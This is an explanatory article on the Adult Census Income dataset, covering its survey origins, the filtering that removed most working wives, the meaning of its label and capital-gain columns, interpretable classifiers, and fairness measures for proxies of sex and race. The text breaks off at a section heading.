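# The Adult Census Income dataset as a test of interpretable classifiers, and its proxies for race and sex

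## What is the Adult dataset, and why are interpretable classifiers tested on it?

The Adult dataset, also called Census Income, is a table of 48,842 people who answered a US government household survey in March 1994. Each row lists 14 features of one person, including age, education, occupation, race and sex, and a label that records whether the person's income was above $50,000 a year. The task is to predict the label from the features. Researchers use the dataset to test classifiers, which are functions that assign a case to one of several classes fixed in advance. It is used in research on interpretable classifiers, whose whole decision process a person can read, and in research on classifiers that treat groups of people fairly.

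Barry Becker, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the rows from Census Bureau files, keeping only people who passed a filter for age, income, survey weight and working hours. He and a colleague, Ronny Kohavi, donated the data to a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The dataset's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), gives the donation date as 30 April 1996 and offers the data for download under an open license. The donors gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, compared the columns one at a time with Census records and traced them to the March 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the official US unemployment figures.

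### The features, and one record

The table lists all 14 features, as named in the data file, with the values for the first person in the file.

| Feature | Meaning | Values in the data | First record |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years | 17 to 90, median 37 | 39 |
| workclass | Type of employer | 8 categories; 2,799 missing | State-gov |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight, for estimates about the whole population | 12,285 to 1,490,400 | 77516 |
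| education | Highest level of schooling | 16 categories | Bachelors |
| education-num | The same level as a number | 1 to 16 | 13 |
| marital-status | Marital status | 7 categories | Never-married |
| occupation | Type of job | 14 categories; 2,809 missing | Adm-clerical |
| relationship | Role within the household | 6 categories | Not-in-family |
| race | Race | 5 categories | White |
| sex | Sex | Female, Male | Male |
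| capital-gain | Profit from selling assets, in dollars | 0 to 99,999; zero for 44,807 people | 2174 |
| capital-loss | Loss from selling assets, in dollars | 0 to 4,356; zero for 46,560 people | 0 |
| hours-per-week | Usual weekly hours of work | 1 to 99, median 40 | 40 |
| native-country | Country of origin | 41 categories; 857 missing | United-States |

The first record describes a 39-year-old white man from the United States who has never married and does not live with family. He has a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week in a clerical job for a state government. He had $2,174 in capital gains and no capital losses, and his income is labeled as $50,000 or less. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes this row. The next row describes a 50-year-old white husband, also with a bachelor's degree, who is self-employed in a managerial job and works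 only 13 hours a week. His income is also labeled as $50,000 or less.

Education appears twice in the dataset, once in words and once as a number, so the second column adds nothing to a model that uses both. The column fnlwgt describes the survey more than the person, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) drops it, following several earlier studies. Capital gains are zero for 92% of people and capital losses for 95%, so these columns provide little information about most people but may be very informative about the rest.

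The people are mostly white and mostly men. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, give the shares by race as 85.5% White, 9.6% Black, 3.1% Asian or Pacific Islander, 1.0% American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.8% Other. Respondents reported their own race and sex, but had to choose among the categories the survey offered. There are 32,650 men and 16,192 women. (Le Quy and colleagues list nine missing entries for sex, but their own counts of men and women add up to the full 48,842, and the repository's page shows no gap in that column.)

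### The label, the split and the score to beat

Of the people in the table, 23.93% have an income above $50,000, so a program that always answered "not above" would be right 76.07% of the time. This is the baseline for judging any accuracy on Adult. A model with 85% accuracy is only about nine points better, out of a possible 24.

The baseline accuracy depends slightly on how researchers treat missing values, which occur only in the workclass, occupation and native-country columns and affect 3,620 records, or 7.4% of the total. Many researchers delete these records and work with the remaining 45,222. Others keep them, and Le Quy and colleagues found that some papers do not make clear which they did. Among the complete records, 24.78% of people have incomes above $50,000, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, so always predicting an income of $50,000 or less is right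 75.22% of the time. Subtraction shows that only about 13% of the people with missing values are above $50,000, a figure the documentation does not give. Deleting their records therefore removes a group that is poorer than the rest, though the group is small enough that overall accuracy changes by less than a percentage point.

The dataset comes randomly split into 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records. Deleting incomplete records leaves 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. Researchers fit a model on the training records and report its accuracy on the test records, which they did not use to fit it.

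### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

Three types of interpretable classifier recur in work on Adult, and a small invented example is enough to tell them apart. A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches decides:

1. If capital-gain is above $7,000, predict "above".
2. Otherwise, if the person is married and education-num is at least 13, predict "above".
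3. Otherwise, predict "not above".

The clerk in the first record has a capital gain of $2,174 and has never married, so none of the earlier rules apply to him, and the last line predicts his income correctly. The self-employed manager in the second record has no capital gain, but he is married and has a bachelor's degree (level 13), so the list wrongly predicts "above". A reader can see which rule caused the mistake and can guess that it failed because he works 13 hours a week. Adding a fourth rule at the top corrects this: if hours-per-week is below 20, predict "not above".

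The order of the rules now matters. Someone who works ten hours a week and has a capital gain of $20,000 gets "not above" because the rule about hours comes first. If the rule about capital gains came first, the same person would get "above". So nobody can interpret a rule in the middle of a list by itself, because it applies only to people who did not match any earlier rule.

A *rule set* is an unordered collection of rules. Each rule describes some people who are above the line, and the prediction is "above" if any rule matches. This makes each rule easier to understand on its own, but exceptions take more conditions to express. No rule can override the others, so the condition about hours would have to be added to every rule it applies to.

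A *decision tree* classifies a person through a series of questions. The first question, at the root, might be whether the person is married. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Every path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule, and each person follows exactly one path. Programs usually build trees from the top down. They pick the question that best separates the classes, divide the records by the answer, repeat this within each part, and finally prune branches that contribute little.

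None of the three is inherently readable, because whether a classifier is interpretable depends at least as much on its size as on its type. A tree with eight leaves fits on a page, but one with thousands of nodes is in practice as opaque as the models it was meant to improve on.

### Sensitive attributes, proxies and two measures of fairness

Sex and race are the *sensitive attributes* in Adult, meaning features on which decisions should not be based. Some studies add age. Removing the sex and race columns does not remove the information in them, because other columns may act as *proxies*, which are features or combinations of features from which one can infer a sensitive attribute. A common example, which Le Quy and colleagues repeat, is the ZIP code as a proxy for race in American cities. Adult has no ZIP codes, but one can infer sex from the values "Husband" and "Wife" in its relationship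 column.

To say how differently a classifier treats two groups, one needs a measure, and two are standard. Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, each equal to 1 for "above $50,000" and 0 otherwise. P(A | B) is the share of the people in group B for whom A holds. Then:

Demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | women)

Equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women)

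The demographic parity gap is the difference between the sexes in how often the model predicts a high income, regardless of actual income. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference measured only among people who actually have a high income. Equalized odds is stricter because it also compares predictions for people without a high income. These measures work the same way for race, though many studies first merge the four smaller categories into "non-white".

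One can compute the demographic parity gap without a model by using the true labels in place of predictions. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2023) reports that about 30% of the men in Adult and about 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so the gap in the data is 19 percentage points. That is roughly 9,800 men and 1,800 women, which means women make up about 15% of the high earners, though they are a third of the dataset.

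Given those two base rates, always predicting "not above" is correct for 70% of men and 89% of women, so a model can easily be more accurate for women than for men without being any better at recognizing high-earning women. A classifier that reproduced every label would have an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 19 points. A classifier that always predicted "not above" would be useless but would have no gap on either measure.

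Closing the demographic parity gap also requires a minimum error rate. If a model predicts a high income for a share r of a group whose true share is p, it must be wrong about at least |r − p| of that group. The true shares differ between men and women, so predicting equal rates forces errors on at least one sex. The total is smallest when these errors fall on women, the smaller group. The model would then have to predict a high income for 30% of women, 19 points above the true share, and since women are a third of the dataset, at least 6% of all predictions would be wrong. Classifiers on Adult get around 15% of cases wrong anyway, so the bound is not much of a constraint in practice and does not by itself show whether a model must lose accuracy to reach parity.

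Measuring equal opportunity requires a model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly identified 6,000 of the 9,800 high-earning men and 900 of the 1,800 high-earning women. It would have found 61% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 11 percentage points.

Whether a model appears to widen or narrow the income gap between men and women can depend on how the gap is measured. O'Neill and Costello report the results of Cunningham and Delany, who in 2021 trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, on Adult. It predicted a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 19 in the data. But the ratio between the two rates grew. Men are about 2.7 times as likely as women to have a high income in the data, and about 3.3 times as likely in the predictions. This is because the forest underestimated the share of high earners in both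 groups, but by a larger proportion among women.

### From a paper on readable models to a standard test for fairness

Kohavi's 1996 paper *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* introduced the Adult dataset, and readability was one of the paper's aims. It called interpretability, "the ability to understand the output of the induction algorithm", a crucial step in many data-mining tasks. It compared decision trees and naive Bayes, two methods already regarded as easy to understand, and proposed a mixture of the two.

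Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. For each class it takes the share of that class in the training data and multiplies it by the frequency, within the class, of every value in the record:

P(class) × P(age | class) × P(education | class) × … 

Naive Bayes predicts the class with the larger product. The multiplication is correct only if the features are independent of one another within each class, and on Adult they are not. The two education columns record the same fact, so naive Bayes counts it twice, and marital status overlaps with the relationship column. Kohavi showed that the method often works well regardless, but that on some larger datasets, including Adult, it falls behind a decision tree as the training data grows. Its estimates settle early and further records hardly change them, while a tree can keep adding distinctions. A tree's weakness is that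 each question divides the data, so after enough questions the prediction at each leaf is based on only a handful of records.

Kohavi's hybrid, NBTree, is a decision tree with a naive Bayes classifier in each leaf instead of a single answer. At every node, the program tries a split on each feature and uses cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on some of the records and checking on the rest) to estimate how accurate separate naive Bayes classifiers would be on the resulting parts. If the best split beats a single naive Bayes classifier by a large enough margin, the program divides the data and repeats the process on each part. Otherwise, it makes the node a leaf.

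On Adult, the hybrid NBTree had a lower error rate than either of the methods it combines. The Toronto notes list error rates of 14.10% for NBTree, 15.54% for the decision-tree program C4.5 and 16.12% for naive Bayes. NBTree also produced a much smaller tree than C4.5, which Kohavi counted in its favor because ordinary trees with thousands of nodes "could be extremely hard to interpret". The smaller tree may not be much easier to interpret, though, because each leaf is a whole table of probabilities, which gives the reader more to take in at the end of each path. The same notes give results for 13 other algorithms and call the dataset a "hard domain with a nice number of records".

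Fairness researchers began using Adult 13 years later. The earliest use that Ding and colleagues know of is in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a data-mining workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy. They wanted an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, meaning a demographic parity gap of zero, and proposed two ways to achieve this. According to Ding and colleagues, Calders and his coauthors chose Adult partly because it contained sensitive attributes. An earlier paper on discrimination, by Pedreschi and colleagues, had used a much smaller set of German loan records, which never became as widely used.

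In 2013 Zemel and colleagues brought the dataset to a wider audience with a method called learning fair representations, which replaces each person's record with a new description. This description keeps as much of the original information as possible while making predictions satisfy demographic parity. The method became a standard baseline, which gave researchers who compared their own methods with it a reason to test them on the same data.

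By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult. In a stricter count, Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021 and found Adult in 118, about one in five. COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in Florida, came second with 81, and the German loan records third with 35. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey of techniques for making classifiers fairer, covers 32 methods that had been tested on Adult and 15 tested on the German data, the next most common dataset. Adult is also one of a few standard examples in two widely used software toolkits for measuring and reducing unfairness, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, so a newcomer who follows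 a tutorial may well meet Adult before any other dataset.

Fabris and colleagues think the popularity of these datasets is self-reinforcing. Once a few influential papers had used them, later researchers had good reason to do the same, both to allow comparison and to show that they had not made up data to suit their algorithm. This is probably right, and it makes the counts weak evidence of quality, since a dataset can become standard for reasons that have little to do with how well it represents anything. The counts also cover fairness papers, so they are less informative about research on readable models, where the case for Adult has to rest on what is in the table.

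### Why the data suits readable models

One reason to test interpretable classifiers on Adult is that anyone can understand its columns. A reader can judge whether a rule such as "married, with at least a bachelor's degree" is plausible without an expert to explain it. On pixels or unnamed measurements, the same rule-learning program would produce short conditions that a reader couldn't interpret.

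The rules of an interpretable classifier are only informative if the columns they name are correctly documented. The Census Bureau documented the variables behind Adult well, and readers can look up what each one recorded, except for fnlwgt. The popular version of the German loan data, by contrast, came with faulty documentation. The coding of its column for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German. One code in the column for marital status and sex covered both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, which makes it impossible to recover a borrower's sex. Fabris and colleagues point out that the reversed coding does not change any numerical result, because a classifier's accuracy is the same whatever its inputs are called. But a printed rule that used the reversed column would be the opposite of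 what the data shows.

Adult also mixes six numeric columns with eight categorical ones, and a rule learner has to handle both. It must find thresholds for the numbers, such as 40 hours a week, and decide which values to single out or group together in categories with 14 or 41 values. Many methods require the researcher to do part of this work beforehand. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, cut weekly hours into three bands and reduced native country to "US" and "non-US" before they analyzed how the columns depend on one another. Such choices limit which rules a program can find, and two papers that report results "on Adult" may have given their programs different tables.

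The dataset is also a convenient size. The training and test files together take up less than six megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can handle them, but the test set is big enough to tell similar models apart. For a model that is right about 85% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy on 16,281 test records (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.3 percentage points. NBTree's lead of 1.4 points over C4.5 is much larger than that. The German data has only 1,000 records. With a third of them held back for testing, the standard error would be about two points, so a 1.4-point lead would mean very little.

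Some measures are less certain because they depend on few records. Only about 600 of the test records belong to women earning above $50,000, and the equal opportunity gap depends on the share of them that the model correctly identifies. The uncertainty in that share alone is around two percentage points. It is far larger for the smaller racial groups. The whole dataset has fewer than 500 people in the American Indian or Eskimo category, and only some of them are in the test set and earn above $50,000. Merging the groups into "non-white" makes the estimates more stable but hides any differences between the groups.

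The dataset comes already split into training and test sets. Researchers who use this split can compare their models directly if they also agree on whether to delete incomplete records and how to prepare the columns, but they often don't.

The two lines of research meet in Adult because the table includes sex and race alongside features that anyone can interpret. With a large black-box model, a researcher can measure a gap between men and women but has to infer where it comes from. With a rule list, the researcher can read whether sex or race appears in a condition and, if neither does, which other conditions separate men from women. Adult gives researchers plenty to examine this way, because its labels have a 19-point gap between men and women and its columns include marriage, household role, occupation and hours.

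Fabris and colleagues, however, call Adult's prediction task contrived. COMPAS and the German data each come from a decision that institutions make, about releasing a defendant or granting a loan, while nobody needs to guess from a person's schooling and marital status whether their income in the early 1990s exceeded $50,000. This doesn't make Adult less useful for comparing algorithms, but it limits what "fair" can mean here, because a wrong prediction denies nobody a job or a loan.

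## How did the survey and the extraction rules shape the data?

The donors' notes on Adult don't include the original survey's column names, so anyone who wants to know what a feature recorded must first find the source file. The documentation of Census-Income (KDD), a related dataset that Kohavi also helped create, led Ding and colleagues to the March 1994 supplement of the CPS. They obtained it through IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's records to researchers. The data included more than 400 candidate variables for Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the label).

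For each column, they searched by keyword for plausible variables, translated the survey's codes into Adult's, and looked for the nearest counterpart of every Adult row in the table they had built so far. They accepted a variable only if every row had a counterpart that matched exactly on it and all the earlier ones. The test gets harder with each column. Any year's survey would contain a 39-year-old white man, but few would contain one with a bachelor's degree, a clerical job in state government, a 40-hour week and a capital gain of $2,174.

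Thirteen of the 15 columns matched. The native-country column matched only after Ding and colleagues recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Adult's list of countries includes neither, and the researchers do not know why. Some of the 857 missing entries in that column therefore probably belong to people whose country the survey recorded. The fnlwgt column matched none of the survey weights available from IPUMS CPS, though one had a similar distribution.

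Ding and colleagues then applied the donors' filter to the survey, leaving out the condition on fnlwgt. This left 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult has, and they think the missing condition explains the difference. The other three conditions therefore account for nearly everyone the donors removed.

### A survey in March about the year before

The incomes in Adult are from 1993. The Census Bureau's documentation, *Current Population Survey, March/April 1994 Match File*, explains that data on employment and income refer to the preceding year, while demographic data refer to the time of the survey. Someone who married in February 1994 would therefore be listed as married, but with their income from 1993, when they were single.

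The two time frames may also explain most of Adult's missing values. If Adult used the same variables as its sister dataset, Census-Income (KDD), a person who worked in 1993 but had no job in March 1994 would have working hours but no employer or occupation. OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets, traces the employer and occupation columns of Census-Income (KDD) to variables whose names begin with A, which in the Census file belong to the regular monthly interview. The measure of hours in Adult's filter, HRSWK, has no such prefix, so it probably comes from the supplement about the previous year. This explanation would fit the lower incomes of the people with missing values. Fabris and colleagues instead suggest recording problems or respondents who could not remember.

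Each month the bureau interviewed about 57,000 households, which had about 112,000 members aged 15 or over. The sample left out people in institutions such as prisons. In March the bureau added about 2,500 Hispanic households, as well as members of the armed forces who lived with their families.

When someone did not answer an income question, the Census Bureau copied the answer of a respondent with similar demographic and economic characteristics, a method known as "hot deck" imputation. Adult has no column marking the copied answers. In the affected rows, the bureau's matching partly creates the link between a person's traits and income.

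### What fnlwgt measures

The name fnlwgt stands for "final weight", the number of people in the population whom one respondent represents. The Census documentation gives it as a product of five factors:

final weight = basic weight × special sampling adjustment × noninterview adjustment × first-stage ratio × second-stage ratio

The basic weight is the inverse of a person's chance of selection, so someone with a one in 2,000 chance would stand for 2,000 people. The next two factors correct for unusual sampling situations and for households that gave no interview. The two ratios adjust the sample to match the known makeup of the population.

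The last two digits of each weight in Adult are decimals, written without a point. The clerk in the first record, whose weight appears as 77516, therefore stands for about 775 people. If the weights were whole numbers, the 48,842 people in the data would represent at least 600 million, more than twice the US population of the time, even if everyone had the smallest weight, 12,285.

A weight comes from the survey's design, and two people with the same values in every other column can have different weights because the bureau sampled their areas at different rates. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.01 between fnlwgt and the label, and advises against using it as a feature. Another reason to drop it from readable models is that a rule such as "if fnlwgt is above 200,000" describes nothing about a person that a reader could judge.

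The weights are useful for estimating figures for the whole population, but they change little here. In the training records, 24.1% of people are above $50,000 before weighting and 23.9% after. Adult may also contain the wrong weight for this purpose. For income data, the Census documentation recommends a separate March supplement weight, which gives a husband and wife the same value. The weight variable in Adult's filter is named AFNLWGT, and the initial A suggests that it is the ordinary monthly weight. Neither weight can correct for the people the filter removed.

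### The filter and the missing wives

The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives the full filter: AAGE > 16, AGI > 100, AFNLWGT > 1 and HRSWK > 0. The donors wanted a set of "reasonably clean records". The conditions on age and hours limit the data to people aged 17 or over who worked, which excludes most retired people, full-time homemakers and students without jobs. The condition on weight removes few people, if any. Requiring more than $100 of adjusted gross income (AGI) probably removed thousands of people who had some income, although it looks like a simple check for having any.

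According to IPUMS CPS, adjusted gross income is a person's taxable income before tax, minus certain items such as retirement contributions and alimony paid. The bureau simulated tax returns on a computer to estimate this figure, because the March questionnaire contains no questions about taxes, as its report *Measuring the Effect of Benefits and Taxes on Income and Poverty* notes. *Tax Variable Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, by Amy O'Hara, describes how the bureau's tax model first groups the people in a household into tax units by marital status. The model then applies the tax authority's rules on who may share a return and treats each unit as single, married filing jointly, head of household or not filing.

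A joint return has one adjusted gross income for two people, so the bureau had to decide whose record to put it in. According to the IPUMS CPS documentation, the variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, covers all persons, "however value is from tax filing unit head". Taken alone, this could mean that both spouses' records contain the head's value or that only the head's does. If only the head's does, the other spouse has no adjusted gross income on record, and the filter deletes that spouse regardless of earnings.

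The counts in Adult support the second reading. The data has 19,716 husbands and 2,331 wives, a ratio of more than eight to one. Differences in employment cannot explain this ratio, because most married women of working age had jobs by the 1990s. An undocumented extra step is also unlikely, because Ding and colleagues came within 689 people of Adult's size using only age, hours and adjusted gross income. The documentation and the counts strongly suggest that the filter removed most working wives, though neither Ding and colleagues nor IPUMS CPS draws that conclusion.

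In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 1994, somewhat more than half of employed women were married and living with their husbands, but wives are only 14% of the women in Adult. The table has about 13,900 other women, so if wives were just half of all the women, there would be about 13,900 wives too, at least 11,000 more than there are. Adding the missing wives would raise women's share of the data from 33% to about 46%, roughly their share of employed Americans in 1994. The filter can therefore account for nearly the whole shortage of women in Adult.

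The tax model presumably made the 2,331 remaining wives the heads of their units, so their husbands' records would be the ones missing.

About 60% of the men in Adult are husbands, so a comparison of the sexes is mostly a comparison of married men with unmarried women. The 19-point income gap between men and women therefore partly reflects this difference in marital status. Marital status is also a much stronger clue to a person's sex in Adult than among American workers in general.

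### What other researchers noticed

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) found that the women in Adult are more often in their early twenties than the men, and more often Black. They were testing a method for removing the influence of sex from data. The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others. Earlier studies had used a graph of Adult in which sex has no connection with age or race, as one would expect in a whole population. Plečko and Meinshausen attributed the differences to sampling and used only a subsample of the data to reduce the bias.

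The missing wives would produce both patterns. Married women are on average older than unmarried women, and a smaller share of Black women than of white women were married in the 1990s, so removing wives leaves the remaining women younger and more often Black. Some of the difference would probably appear in any sample of workers, because employment rates also differ by sex, age and race. If the missing wives are the main cause, subsampling can at best make the remaining men and women more alike in age and race, but it cannot restore the records that the filter removed.

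Fabris and colleagues documented Adult in two standard forms, a datasheet that answers more than fifty questions about how and why the dataset came about and a "nutrition label" that summarizes its variables in numbers. They praise the original survey for its trained and paid interviewers, its consenting respondents and a sample designed to represent the US population, but say the donors later filtered this sample "somewhat arbitrarily". They also warn that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, so Adult may place some people below the $50,000 line who belong above it. Their summary describes the resulting sample as the US working population, which overstates its coverage if most working wives are absent.

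They use the term "documentation debt" for a research field's reliance on poorly described data, and they distinguish data that nobody has described well from data whose description does not reach its users. Adult's problem is largely the second kind. The note about tax filing unit heads is public, but it is on a website for social scientists, under a variable name that Adult does not use.

### Whose income the label records

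Adjusted gross income may also be the source of the label. The task is described in Adult's documentation only as predicting whether a person's income is over $50,000, and Ding and colleagues treat this as individual income. But adjusted gross income is the only income measure in the filter, and married people's labels seem to reflect the couple's combined income. In the training file, 745 of the 1,568 wives (48%) are labeled above $50,000, compared with 45% of husbands and only about 5% of other women.

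The label is probably the income of a tax unit, which is the same as individual income only for people who file alone. If it were individual income, the wives would be about ten times as likely as other working women to earn more than $50,000. The tax model may have raised the wives' rate by tending to choose a wife as head when she was the main earner, but joint incomes explain more simply why that rate is so close to the husbands'.

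Suppose that a husband and wife each earned $30,000 in 1993, for a combined $60,000. On this reading, the husband's record is labeled "above $50,000" and the wife's record is not in the dataset. A rule that predicts a high income for married people would classify him correctly, partly because his label includes his wife's salary.

### Capital gains that nobody reported

The capital-gain and capital-loss columns come from the same simulated tax returns. IPUMS CPS's *CAPGAIN* states that the bureau did not get these values by asking respondents. The amounts cover the previous calendar year and can belong to a couple who file jointly. They are net figures, so at least one of the two columns is always zero. As with adjusted gross income, the note on the original variable, IPUMS CPS's *UH_CPGAIN_A1*, states that the value is from the tax filing unit head. A husband's record may therefore show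 gains from assets that his wife sold.

O'Hara explains that from 1979 to 2002 the bureau's tax model took mean gains and losses from tables published by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and assigned them to records at random. The national totals were about right because the bureau fixed them in advance, but the distribution across people was uneven. For the 2004 and 2005 surveys, the bureau copied values from the most similar real tax record, so that a person's gains and deductions at least came from the same return. The data in Adult is from the period of random assignment.

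The amounts in Adult look like the result of this procedure, since real sales of shares and property would probably not repeat the same figures so often. The 2,712 people in the training file with a capital gain have only 118 different amounts among them, and 347 of them have a gain of exactly $15,024.

Capital gains help predict income, which purely random amounts would not do. All 347 people with a gain of $15,024, for example, are above the $50,000 line. One possible reason is that the tables gave separate means for different income levels, so the model assigned larger gains to people with larger incomes. O'Hara does not say how the old model divided the tables. If it did so by income, the bureau derived the capital-gain column partly from income, and a classifier that uses the column is partly recovering the bureau's calculation. If the label is adjusted gross income, a second reason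 is that capital gains are part of the total the classifier has to predict.

The highest value in the capital-gain column, 99999, is best read as "$99,999 or more". Fabris and colleagues explain it as a top code, a cap that the bureau places on large amounts to protect people's identities. IPUMS CPS, in its standardized version of the variable, uses 99997 for the top code and 99999 for people to whom the question does not apply. In Adult, 99999 cannot mean that the question does not apply, because the variable covers everyone aged 15 or over and the youngest person in the dataset is 17. The value is also far above the next largest gain in the training file, $41,310.

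All 159 people in the training file with this value have incomes above $50,000. If the label is adjusted gross income, this is expected, because a gain of that size alone puts almost anyone above the threshold. The Census Bureau's usual definition of income excludes capital gains, so under that definition the gain would not count toward the $50,000.

The cap has little effect on a rule or a decision tree, because a condition such as "capital-gain above $7,000" depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls. It matters more for methods that use the amount itself, because the 159 people at the cap make up one in 200 of the training records but account for almost half of the total capital gain.

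## Which features reveal a person's sex or race?

The relationship column, with its values "Husband" and "Wife", reveals the sex of nearly half the people in Adult. Race is harder to recover. The native-country column reveals it for more than half of the Asian people in the data, but for very few Black people.

Proxy capacity is how well one can recover a sensitive attribute from a feature. One can measure it as an average over the whole population, or take only the people who share one value, such as "Wife", and find what share of them belong to a group. All but three of the 2,331 people listed as "Wife" in Adult are women, so by the second measure the value is an almost perfect marker. But wives are only 14% of the women in Adult, because the donors' filter removed most of the working wives, so the value gets a modest score when averaged over everyone.

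### Averages over the whole population

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature X reduces uncertainty about an attribute Z:

I(X; Z) = Σ P(x, z) × log [ P(x, z) / (P(x) × P(z)) ]

The sum covers every pairing of a feature value x with an attribute value z. If the feature and attribute are independent, P(x, z) equals P(x) × P(z), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. The score is highest when the feature determines the attribute, where it equals the original uncertainty about the attribute, −Σ P(z) × log P(z).

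Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, calculated this score for the six categorical features other than sex and race. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their figures match a calculation using natural logarithms. On that scale, the maximum is 0.635 for sex and about 0.55 for race, given each group's share of Adult. The table shows each score, both as published and as a percentage of the maximum.

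| Feature | Score for sex | Share of maximum | Score for race | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relationship | 0.271 | 43% | 0.017 | 3% |
| marital-status | 0.112 | 18% | 0.012 | 2% |
| occupation | 0.099 | 16% | 0.012 | 2% |
| workclass | 0.013 | 2% | 0.007 | 1% |
| education | 0.005 | 1% | 0.001 | under 1% |
| native-country | 0.002 | under 1% | 0.094 | 17% |

Relationship is the strongest candidate proxy for sex, and native-country is the strongest for race. Relationship's score of 0.271 means that the column removes over two-fifths of the uncertainty about a person's sex, since the scale does not run to 1. The percentages cannot be added across features, because marital status and relationship contain largely the same information.

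Cramér's V is another average. It compares the number of people in each cell of a table with the number one would expect if the feature and the attribute were independent:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells, n is the number of people, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. V ranges from 0 (independence) to 1 (perfect association). The counts that Weerts and colleagues published for relationship and sex give a V of about 0.65.

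Those counts also show what the averages hide:

| Relationship | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 0% |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 100% |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 77% |
| Not-in-family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 47% |
| Other-relative | 689 | 817 | 46% |
| Own-child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 45% |

Husbands and wives make up 45% of the data, and the relationship column leaves almost no doubt about their sex. It is only a weak clue for people living with parents, with other relatives or outside a family. A single score, such as 0.271 or 0.65, combines these groups and so doesn't show how much they differ.

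Weerts and colleagues, who study EU discrimination law, therefore looked at individual values as well. EU courts treat a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a sensitive attribute much as they treat the attribute itself, and a decision-maker generally cannot defend using it by showing that it predicts well. They think "Husband" and "Wife" almost certainly qualify, because a married person of the other sex would by definition have the other label. They doubt that a court would find native-country inextricably linked to race. All 23 people from Laos in Adult are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

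### A threshold that depends on the size of the group

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) turns the inspection of single values into a test with a fixed rule. Sharma works for Upstart Network, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test takes one feature and one group at a time. For each value of the feature, it calculates what share of the people with that value belong to the group, and it flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold T. For numeric features, the analyst divides the values into bands and chooses their width. Narrow bands can pick out a small cluster of group members but produce more false alarms.

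Setting T to a fixed share, such as 95%, would flag weak clues to membership in large groups and miss strong clues to membership in small ones. For a group that is half the population, a value reaches 95% if it is 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. That ratio would have to be about 614 for a group that is 3% of the population, but only 4.75 for a group that is 80%.

Sharma fixes the ratio instead. It is a *Bayes factor*, B, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one possibility over another. Let π be the group's share of the whole population and p its share among people with the value. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the value are the original odds multiplied by B:

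p / (1 − p) = B × π / (1 − π)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Women make up 33.2% of Adult, and Sharma sets B at 19, so T is (19 × 0.332) / (0.668 + 19 × 0.332) = 6.308 / 6.976 = 0.904. The test therefore flags a value for women if at least 90.4% of the people who have it are women. The threshold is 97.5% for men, 99.1% for White people, 66.8% for Black people, 37.9% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, 15.6% for American Indians and 13.7% for the category "Other".

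Because these thresholds are low, most people who have a value flagged for "Other" may still belong to another group. The flag means that the value is much more common in "Other" than outside it. The test measures how strongly the value supports membership in a group, not how likely a particular person with that value is to belong to it.

When only a few people have a value, a high share of them can be in the group by chance. Sharma therefore compares the threshold with a cautious estimate, the lower end of a range of plausible shares. If s of the n people with a value are in the group, this estimate is the fifth percentile of a beta distribution with parameters s + ½ and n − s + ½. The Adult results also leave out values with fewer than 30 people.

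A simulation by Sharma supports the argument that averages can hide a revealing value. Sharma generated artificial features linked to a group that made up 20% of the population. One feature rose smoothly with membership, and another was a rare value that 1% of people had. At the same strength of evidence, a Bayes factor of 19, the group's highest share was 81% for the smooth feature and 74% for the rare one. But mutual information was 0.204 for the smooth feature and 0.009 for the rare one, and Cramér's V was 0.65 and 0.16. An analyst who screened features by mutual information would probably have dismissed the rare value.

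### Which values the test flags

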